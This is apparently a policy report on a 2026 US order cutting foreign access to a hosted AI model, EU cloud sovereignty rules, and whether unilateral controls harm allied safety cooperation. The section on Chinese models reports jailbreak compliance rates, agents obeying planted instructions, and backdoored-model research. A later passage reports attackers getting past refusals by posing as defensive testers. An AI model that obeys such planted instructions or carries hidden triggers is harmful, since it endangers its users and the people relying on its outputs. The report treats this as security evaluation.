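The risk of losing access to American services became more concrete in 2025. In February President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to serve a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

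Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged Khan's disconnection, which it said followed discussions with the court, so the two versions mostly agree. The public statements did not make clear who had closed the account.

An American order against one official had still deprived him of an everyday work tool in a country allied with the United States. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. In their *Joint Statement* of October 30, 2026, Canada and the European Union said they deeply regretted American sanctions on the court.

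### What governments had started before June 2026

The European Union had been working on the Cloud and AI Development Act for some time before the June order. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025) briefed members of the European Parliament on the coming proposal in December 2025. Early in 2026 a large cross-party majority in Parliament called for an ambitious version, according to Heise's *Digital liberation*. The Commission presented its text on June 3, nine days before the order.

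The German armed forces were among the buyers that did not wait for the law. In April 2026 they decided not to use the American company Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and looked at European alternatives instead (Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*).

Other allies had also committed or planned public money by then.

| Plan | Announced | Public money |
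|---|---|---|
| Canada's computing strategy for sovereign AI | December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion over five years |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | €10 billion on offer since July 2026 |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | June 2025 | Up to £500 million |
| South Korea's competition to build national models | August 2025 | About ₩530 billion |
| Japan's support for a domestic model developer | December 2025, in press reports | About ¥1 trillion over five years |

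The June order may explain some of the speed and publicity of the push for sovereign AI since then. On July 30 the Commission invited companies to bid for seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission hoped its €10 billion would attract another €20 billion from private investors. The seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centers.

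If all €30 billion arrives, each site gets about €4.3 billion, or €43,000 per chip. That has to pay for buildings, power equipment and cooling as well as the chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion was committed. European electricity can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, so the sites will be expensive to run.

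Prime Minister Mark Carney and the EU's leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal on October 30, after the order. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists greater sovereignty among the alliance's aims. In the joint statement, the two sides promise to reduce shared vulnerabilities and build more integrated supply chains. It will take specific projects to show whether these commitments give either side an alternative to American AI.

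### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would change

The proposed Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The law firm Pinsent Masons says they range from basic data localization at level 1 to full insulation from foreign legal and operational control at level 4. A provider could certify itself for level 1 but would have to pay for an independent audit for levels 2 to 4.

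Each EU country would assess which of its public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defense, policing, energy and health. For those activities, public bodies could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the assessment. Other public bodies would need level 1. A body could make an exception if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender within the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

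Level 3 matters most to American companies. The Commission could open it to providers from a foreign country only if that country met six conditions. The conditions include having no measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The order Anthropic received nine days later fits this description. The Commission did not need to foresee that order, because US export and sanctions laws already allowed such orders.

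Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for the proposal, said it should ensure that nobody could activate a "kill switch". She also said that, because of the CLOUD Act, "it is difficult for American companies to reach level 3". But Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* also quotes her saying that most public services would need only level 1 or 2. American providers could therefore keep most public-sector business. Private companies would face no purchasing limits unless the Commission later added rules for critical sectors.

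The levels rate cloud services, not AI models, but a hosted model appears to be a cloud service because customers use it over the internet on someone else's machines. A European cloud service that merely passed a ministry's prompts to an American model would presumably fail the stricter levels, since Virkkunen said the criteria include control of the software supply chain.

The proposal also mildly favors European products. Public buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems would have to consider how much a bid contributes to European industry, but this would count for 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that earned none of those points could still win on price and quality.

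Companies and researchers have criticized the proposal for opposite reasons. The American-led trade association CCIA objected that the proposal discriminates against foreign providers (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). A study by Open Future, a European digital-policy group, concluded that it would more likely preserve the status quo (*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, 2026). CISPE, which represents European cloud companies, warned that it would increase dependence on American technology (MLex, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*).

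These criticisms can be reconciled. Levels 3 and 4 would exclude most American companies from a small number of very sensitive contracts, but Level 2 would let them compete for many of the rest. Amazon or Microsoft can also afford an audit more easily than a small German provider can.

The Act was still going through the EU's legislature on November 18, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). After it enters into force, countries would have a year to complete their first risk assessments, and public bodies would have up to another year to change providers. Even a ministry with very sensitive work might therefore stay with an American cloud for those two years.

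### Dependence at each layer

An AI service needs chips, a data center or cloud to run them, a model, and an application. Europe depends on the United States at every layer, but the effects of a cutoff would differ by layer.

| Layer | Main suppliers to Europe | What a US cutoff would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers, including for the gigafactories | New deliveries; installed chips keep working |
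| Cloud | Three American companies with over 70 percent of the market | Everything customers run there |
| Models | American companies for the best hosted models | Hosted models; downloaded copies keep working |
| Applications | American companies in almost all major software layers | Online services first; installed programs when they need updates or new licenses |

The best-documented figures are for cloud services, where European providers' share of the EU market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Because the market was growing quickly, their sales may still have risen each year. The Commission wants their share to reach 30 percent by 2035, roughly its 2017 level (Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*).

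Europe has some power over chips because American chip designers rely on factories that use machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the gigafactories will reduce dependence on American clouds by buying large numbers of American chips. This is a reasonable trade, though it protects Europe only while those chips remain useful. Chips already installed in Europe keep working after an export ban, while access to rented servers can be cut off the same day.

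No single score covers every developer, but the best American models clearly lead, and the best Chinese ones follow some months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed that gap in July 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. McNeil reported that Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, has not kept pace with American companies or with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The target for entrants in South Korea's competition was 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models, so even its organizers aimed to get close to the frontier rather than lead it.

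Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and builds some of the world's best models, but an American company owns it. Having researchers in Britain doesn't give the British government control over the models.

### When is an alternative worth its cost?

A buyer can compare the expected loss from a cutoff with the price of avoiding it. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cutoff, *C* is the loss it would cause and *A* is the extra yearly cost of the alternative, the alternative pays when

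*p* × *C* > *A*, or, put another way, when *p* > *A* ÷ *C*.

In this invented example, a Danish engineering company uses a hosted American model and loses €20,000 for every day it has no good model. It could move all its work to a weaker model on its own servers, which would cost an extra €500,000 a year, mostly in lost productivity. Or it could keep the American model and pay €30,000 a year to have a second model tested and ready. The table assumes that either choice would prevent the whole loss.

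| Length of cutoff | Loss | Standby pays if the yearly chance is above | Full switch pays if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | €360,000 | 8.3% | 139% |
| 90 days | €1.8 million | 1.7% | 28% |
| 180 days | €3.6 million | 0.8% | 14% |

A threshold of 139 percent means the company would need more than one such cutoff every year to justify a full switch. If the chance is 10 percent, the standby is worth its cost in every row. The full switch isn't worth its cost in any row at that chance, and would be only if the company expected a cutoff of more than 250 days.

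Whether to switch completely depends mostly on how long a cutoff would last. It also depends on how likely one is, but nobody has a good estimate of that, because Washington has cut off foreign users of a commercial AI model in this way only once.

The most important assumption about the standby is that it would prevent the loss. In June 2026 the company could have moved to another American model within a day, but an order covering every American-hosted model would have made that backup worthless. To protect itself against such an order, the company would need a non-American provider, or a downloaded copy of a model and enough computing power to run it. If thousands of companies tried to rent that computing power on the same afternoon, many would not get it.

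This gives governments a reason to spend more than individual buyers would. A bank considers what it would lose if its fraud-detection model were cut off, but not the trouble this would cause its customers. A public data center could also give hospitals and power companies spare capacity that no single hospital would pay for. These are good arguments for reserve capacity, but weaker ones for a national model that everyone has to use every day, because the public would then have to use a less capable model all the time instead of only in an emergency.

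### Are fears of a "kill switch" overblown?

Reiners, who sees the June order as a mistake rather than coercion, also argues that the administration understands how restrictions drive customers away. In 2025 it relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips for China because it thought that restricting sales there would only give the market to Huawei. It would be strange not to apply the same reasoning to allies.

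The argument on the other side doesn't assume that anyone in Washington means harm. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, several British specialists treat the order against Anthropic as an operational risk, like a power failure. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance software company IO, says that businesses' dependence on a few AI providers "has rarely been stress-tested". Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, says that export controls on chips and similar goods usually set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan around them. The Anthropic order gave companies almost no warning.

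Both arguments fit the calculation above, but they support different purchases. An accidental or hasty cutoff is likely to be short, since American companies lose money and officials come under pressure to fix it. The one in June lasted 18 days, which on the Danish company's numbers is long enough to justify a standby if such mistakes happen more than about once in 12 years. Reiners's argument that the order was a mistake doesn't weaken the case for a standby and might strengthen it, because governments make mistakes more often than they blackmail allies.

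A full switch makes sense mainly for someone who expects a long, deliberate cutoff. The evidence on that risk favors Reiners, since the American government has not used access to AI models to coerce an allied government. But Trump threatened in August 2025 to restrict chip exports over other countries' digital rules. A defense ministry that can't tolerate a small chance of a year without AI could reasonably pay for full independence, but most companies could not justify the expense.

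### Trading data centers for access

Some Europeans would rather bargain for access to American models than replace them. Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, attacks two versions of this idea. In the first, Europe offers American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks to build large data centers in exchange for access to their models. In the second, which Caffarra attributes to the policy writer Anton Leicht, Europe combines its industrial data and expertise with frontier models from American labs. Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that the second would make Europe even more dependent on American companies by giving them its most valuable industrial knowledge.

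Caffarra's criticism doesn't remove one advantage of the bargain. If an American company kept its model's weights in a data center near Paris, the French government could at least order the local operator to keep the model running, which it could not do in June 2026.

This protection would be fragile, because the American parent could probably delete the weights remotely and its executives would face criminal penalties at home if they defied Washington. Europe would do better to get the guarantee in writing before granting the permits, while the companies still want them.

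### Chinese models as a substitute

Downloadable Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi are the most capable alternative that an ally can get without US approval. They are cheap to run, and they protect against a cutoff better than most European cloud services do, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a downloaded copy.

Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, which the app sends to servers in China. A company can avoid this privacy problem by running the same model on its own servers, in Milan for example, because no data then goes to China.

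Weak safeguards are a more serious problem. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to buy American AI, and newer Chinese models may do better. Still, the second result matters to any company that lets such a model manage its email.

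Hidden behavior is harder to rule out. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write unsafe code only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and that ordinary safety training may not remove this behavior. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was deliberate and suggested that it might be a side effect of political training, but the flawed code would harm a buyer either way.

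A downloaded copy of a Chinese model also becomes outdated. Its owner depends on the developer to keep publishing better versions, and Beijing could one day forbid their release.

It is hard to measure how far allied countries have turned to Chinese open models, because nobody has to report a download. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers had received about 17 percent of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. The figure covers the whole world, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the model. There is clearer evidence from South Korea, where in January 2026 the government dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest technology companies, from its sovereign model competition because the part of the company's model that processes images came from Alibaba's Qwen.

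South Korea's rule makes sense for a program meant to build national expertise, but a company that only wants protection from a cutoff just needs a copy of a model's weights, whoever made the model. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and OpenAI and Google publish some of theirs. No American order could cut off access to weights already stored on a server in Copenhagen. These models are weaker than the best Chinese ones, which might matter a great deal for a company switching fully, but rather little if it needs a backup for only 18 days.

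## Do unilateral access controls weaken cooperation on AI safety?

Critics who think that controls like the June 2026 order weaken cooperation on AI safety need to show more than that allies react to them. A company in Copenhagen that keeps a downloaded model as a backup has reacted to American controls, but it hasn't stopped anyone from testing models together or sharing warnings. The critics' argument has to be that allies hit by a control trust American supply less, so they build or buy AI elsewhere. On this argument, Washington then loses influence over the systems allies use, and governments find it harder to test models together and to agree on what to restrict.

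Each step can fail even when the one before it happens. If each of the four steps after the control had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of following from the last, all four would happen only 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). This is why an angry speech in Paris is decent evidence of lost trust but weak evidence of worse safety testing.

### What would show each step

| Step | What would show it | Record by early December 2026 |
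|---|---|---|
| A control hits allies | Allied users lose access, or wait longer than Americans | Both happened in June |
| Allies trust American supply less | Buyers plan and pay for a US cutoff | Many statements by politicians, few figures on buyers |
| They build or buy elsewhere | Spending on American AI falls below its earlier trend | New projects, but most plans predate the order |
| Washington loses influence | Allies refuse requests they used to accept | Mixed: the EU joined Pax Silica in June, but several members opposed a US chip bill in November |
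| Safety cooperation gets harder | Fewer joint tests, slower warnings, fewer shared restrictions | A joint test in July, an interruption in September |

Spending is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) provides one from an index published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A much lower American share among projects that started after June would be evidence that allies are buying elsewhere. An increase in the number of projects alone would not show this, since an ally can fill a national data center with American chips.

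The first evidence on testing after the order counted against the critics' view. On July 23, about three weeks after Commerce lifted the controls, the British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. It broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The institutes tested American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability.

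If trust had collapsed, sensitive joint work like this should have stopped. But both governments had an obvious interest in a Chinese model, so this was an easy case for cooperation. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also reports that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists stayed strong after the order, and credits years of joint operations and shared intelligence.

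Joint testing suffered in September because of the White House's request about AISI, not because an ally pulled out. Controls can therefore damage cooperation directly, by shutting out the testers, without anyone first losing trust or changing suppliers. The evidence for this direct route is better than the evidence for the longer route in the table.

Cooperation also probably does not suffer every time Washington loses influence. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe could not fully rely on American assurances, so it built its own system, Galileo. This supports the parts of the argument about trust and alternative supply. But in 2004, before Galileo had a satellite in orbit, the United States and the EU agreed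 to make the two systems work together, and Galileo gave Europe leverage in the negotiations.

The same could happen if European companies built strong models and let American institutes test them. Safety would gain much less if allies switched to downloaded Chinese models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Theories of pressure and cooperation

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments turn shared networks against others. Money and information often pass through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub, and with suitable laws and agencies, can watch what goes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could use its internet companies for surveillance but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut others off. The June letter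 to Anthropic suggests that the United States now has those institutions for hosted AI.

They also expect this power to have limits, because countries stay in a network only as long as they gain more than they lose. American power would most plausibly erode if allies left, since allies control other hubs or could credibly build their own. In AI, allies have only part of that capacity. The Netherlands has ASML, but the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier models, according to an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski use. The theory predicts that allies will complain and prepare alternatives for years before any of them leaves. Events in 2026 so far fit that prediction, but they would also fit a future in which allies never leave.

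Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, asks how one country gets others to join its sanctions. The leading country uses persuasion, threats and promises, and others go along if they believe it will follow through. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, examined 99 cases since 1945 and found that costly sanctions coincided with high levels of cooperation. A government that has accepted heavy costs, or has made its commitments through an international institution, would look bad if it backed down, so its threats and promises are easier to believe. (The connection might also run the other way, if governments accept high costs mainly when they expect allies to join.)

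A control can push others toward common rules only if someone proposes those rules. The June order did harm, at least to Anthropic, but Washington is not known to have asked allies for anything in exchange for lifting it, so they had no agreement to join.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, disputes the common assumption that sanctions work better with more partners. Repeated statistical tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Drezner argues that members of an informal coalition agree to sanctions but later drift back to trading, so the target waits for that to happen. One country acting alone can do better, because "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". A coalition holds if it has the support of an international organization, which reassures members about one another's commitment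 and helps governments resist lobbying at home.

Those sanctions were meant to win concessions, whereas a control on a dangerous model is meant to keep certain actors from getting a capability. The control fails if anyone else supplies that capability, which the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives as one of Congress's reasons for wanting allies to match American controls. Drezner's finding therefore supports acting alone on AI only while no foreign model is a good substitute.

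The theory closest to export controls comes from studies of CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western restrictions. In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno examined how its members managed to cooperate. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw gloomier lessons for today's controls on China. They argue that narrow controls tend to grow, the target finds ways around them, and Washington then loses patience and imposes its rules on allied companies. Controls on a chokepoint work best before the target adapts.

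They also think allies are harder to hold together now. CoCom's members all feared the Soviet Union, met regularly and did at most 10 percent of their trade with its bloc. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and no institution like CoCom coordinates the controls on China. These are good reasons to expect trouble over chip controls. Their satellite example is weaker. They attribute a fall in the American share of the satellite market from 63 to 41 percent to export restrictions, which probably explain only part of it.

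### The case for acting alone

Some AI abilities may be too dangerous to leave available while allies negotiate. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If a newer model made such attacks much more effective, officials might have only days to respond. Allies took much longer to bring in rules matching the American chip controls of October 2022. Japan took nine months and the Netherlands eleven.

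Acting quickly also works better for hosted AI than it did for chips. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Chinese companies stockpiled chips and machines after Washington announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs. Nobody can stockpile access to a hosted model, and the Commerce Department's order took full effect in one evening without help from any other government.

Even a control that eventually fails can delay a rival. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the CIA found soon afterward that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected. But even a delay of a few weeks would be enough to repair the most important flaws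 an AI model had found in a power grid's software.

Pressure from a leading country can also get allies to cooperate. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its chip machine exports only "under significant duress". *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) describes something similar in the spring of 1982, before President Reagan extended his pipeline sanctions to European companies. The European Community had decided to cut imports of about 60 Soviet products, and American officials were using the threat of wider sanctions to get tougher credit terms for Moscow. Reagan then carried out the threat, and the Europeans told their companies to ignore him. Washington seems to have gained more from the threat than from the sanctions, at least at first.

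Acting alone doesn't always cause a crisis. A study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the United States often imposed stricter controls than its CoCom partners had agreed to, and that some of these controls caused few problems with those partners.

Access can also be a reward for accepting safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would buy computing power together and train a frontier model. People in member countries would use it through an API, or licensed organizations in each country would get the weights. In return, members could be required to accept common safety rules. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American technology. Washington can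 offer such a bargain only if it can deny outsiders access to the model.

If members get only API access to the model, Washington can still threaten to withdraw it, but they fear a cutoff as much as before. Giving them the weights removes that fear, but Washington loses its leverage and thieves have more places to steal the model from.

Finally, allies have few alternatives. The joint test of Kimi K3 showed that the best open model was still well behind on serious cyberattacks. A government that resents an American order will probably keep buying American models, as most did after June.

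These arguments make a strong case for letting Washington act first in an emergency, but they don't justify restoring access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions on June 26, after officials had had two weeks to consult allies. Chatham House also points out that restricting a model just before its release doesn't slow development of the next one.

Dependence is also a poor basis for safety work. A government can enforce a chip rule it dislikes, and Washington can check whether the restricted machines arrive in China. But joint testing requires people to look hard for problems and volunteer what they find, and it is much harder to notice when a partner has stopped doing so.

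### Six disputes compared

| Dispute | Result for the control | Result for the coalition | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline, 1981–82 | Failed to stop the pipeline | Allies defied the order, then agreed to talk about trade with the Soviet bloc | Europeans also wanted the gas |
| Encryption, to 2000 | Probably slowed the spread of encryption | Allies kept export limits but rejected key recovery | American companies and lawsuits pushed for the same change |
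| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Blocked sales to China, though some controlled chips got through | Some allied buyers left, and European companies replaced American parts | A telecommunications slump and European investment |
| Chips, 2022–25 | Raised China's costs, but its companies adapted | The Netherlands and Japan joined; other allies protested against quotas | Both partners had their own worries about China |
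| June 2026 order | Cut off foreigners at once, and Americans too | Protests and requests for access, but no known retaliation | It lasted only 18 days |
| AISI dispute, 2026 | Kept at least two rounds of models from British testers | Britain lobbied, and Washington dropped its request | Private talks, so the reason for the reversal is unclear |

None of the six disputes shows every step from a control to worse safety cooperation. The satellite dispute comes closest, because allied buyers lost confidence, European companies developed substitutes and American suppliers lost business. The export rules also hampered something like safety cooperation, a planned European database of hardware failures, but they did so by limiting what Americans could share, and the European substitutes played no part.

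Cooperation among allies worked best when each made its own licensing decisions, as with the Dutch and Japanese chip controls and the Wassenaar limits on encryption. It worked worst when Reagan tried to give orders to companies in Europe. The June order did not give orders to any allied company, which may help explain why governments complained about it but did not retaliate.

Comparing only well-known disputes probably exaggerates the friction, because controls that nobody minded don't become disputes. In 2011, for example, the Defense Department approved nearly all license applications for sending satellite parts to partner countries. But the comparison could miss slow damage. If an allied agency gradually stopped passing warnings to Washington, there might be no protest to record, and six months is too short to find out.

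### Designs that might reduce the friction

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances for allies, like those that countries negotiate for energy and defense supplies. These would include published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Reiners similarly wants Washington to guarantee Europe access to American AI. The strongest objection, which applied to Britain's request in June, is that an exemption for allies covers criminals in those countries too. Any list of exempt countries also leaves some partners just outside it, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with Poland.

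Exempting particular institutions avoids most of this. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest keeping access open for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders when the public loses it. Official testers should be exempt too. The United States and its allies could still disagree about a particular company, as they did over a Korean telecommunications firm, and a later administration could cancel the exemption. Martin's research suggests making cancellation costly, for instance through a formal agreement that obliges the United States to help pay for a replacement service if it cancels.

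Washington could also announce controls in advance and explain its reasons. Reagan reportedly gave the Europeans five hours' warning of his first pipeline sanctions. Nephew proposes that the government consult publicly before it adopts broad new sanctions, as agencies do with ordinary rules, except in a real emergency. For AI, however, officials would probably call almost every case an emergency. With advance notice, attackers would also know to use a model while they still could, and they might learn the jailbreak from a full explanation.

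A time limit would fit AI better. Commerce could act at once, explain its reasons confidentially to allied governments within a few days, and let the control expire after 14 days unless it published reasons for renewal. Under that rule, the June 12 order would have expired on June 26. Lutnick would have had to explain why foreign users should stay cut off from Mythos 5 while American institutions returned to it.

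According to *The Return of Export Controls*, Congress created a related process in a 1988 trade law, which provided for removing many restrictions that the United States imposed but its CoCom partners did not. Even with a time limit, officials can renew a control by habit, using the same vague justification each time. Courts could do little about that under current export law, so Congress would have to ask for evidence supporting each renewal.

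With reciprocal testing, AISI and CAISI would get unreleased models on the same day and tell each other immediately about serious dangers. The main objection is that the exchange would be very unequal. Nearly all the models would come from American companies, and each additional team that can use a model without safeguards is another possible source of leaks. In return, Britain can offer skilled work, such as its part in the Kimi K3 assessment and its investigation of Mythos 5. The exchange would become more equal if other allies joined and their developers, such as Mistral, also let American testers examine new models.

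Commerce could also base its restrictions on what people do with a model instead of their nationality. Export law already restricts help with certain missile, chemical and biological weapons work in this way. A provider would stop everyone, including Americans, from building attack tools, and give verified defenders more freedom. This would fit the danger much better than a nationality rule, but attackers and defenders often make the same requests. In the 2025 spying campaign, the attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to do defensive security testing.

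To tell the two apart, a provider has to know more about its customers and look more closely at their prompts. Allies that already worry about American surveillance might not consider that an improvement. Rules on use also depend on safeguards that work, and officials imposed the June order because they thought Fable 5's had failed. The approach therefore suits a model with a limited number of known customers, like Mythos 5, better than one that anyone can use.

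All of these arrangements would be more credible with an institution behind them, but experts disagree about whether to create one. Wolf and Weinstein argue that the United States used to act alone partly because allied laws allowed few new kinds of controls, and that this has changed. They want a new body modeled on CoCom, and cite the allies' joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal body because they fear it would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and their trade with China, and that the United States would use it for goals unrelated to security.

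Their objection is stronger for chips than for access to American models. South Korea could join an agreement on testing and emergency access without giving up any sales to China. That would change if Washington required members to limit business with China, as it did with the Emirates.
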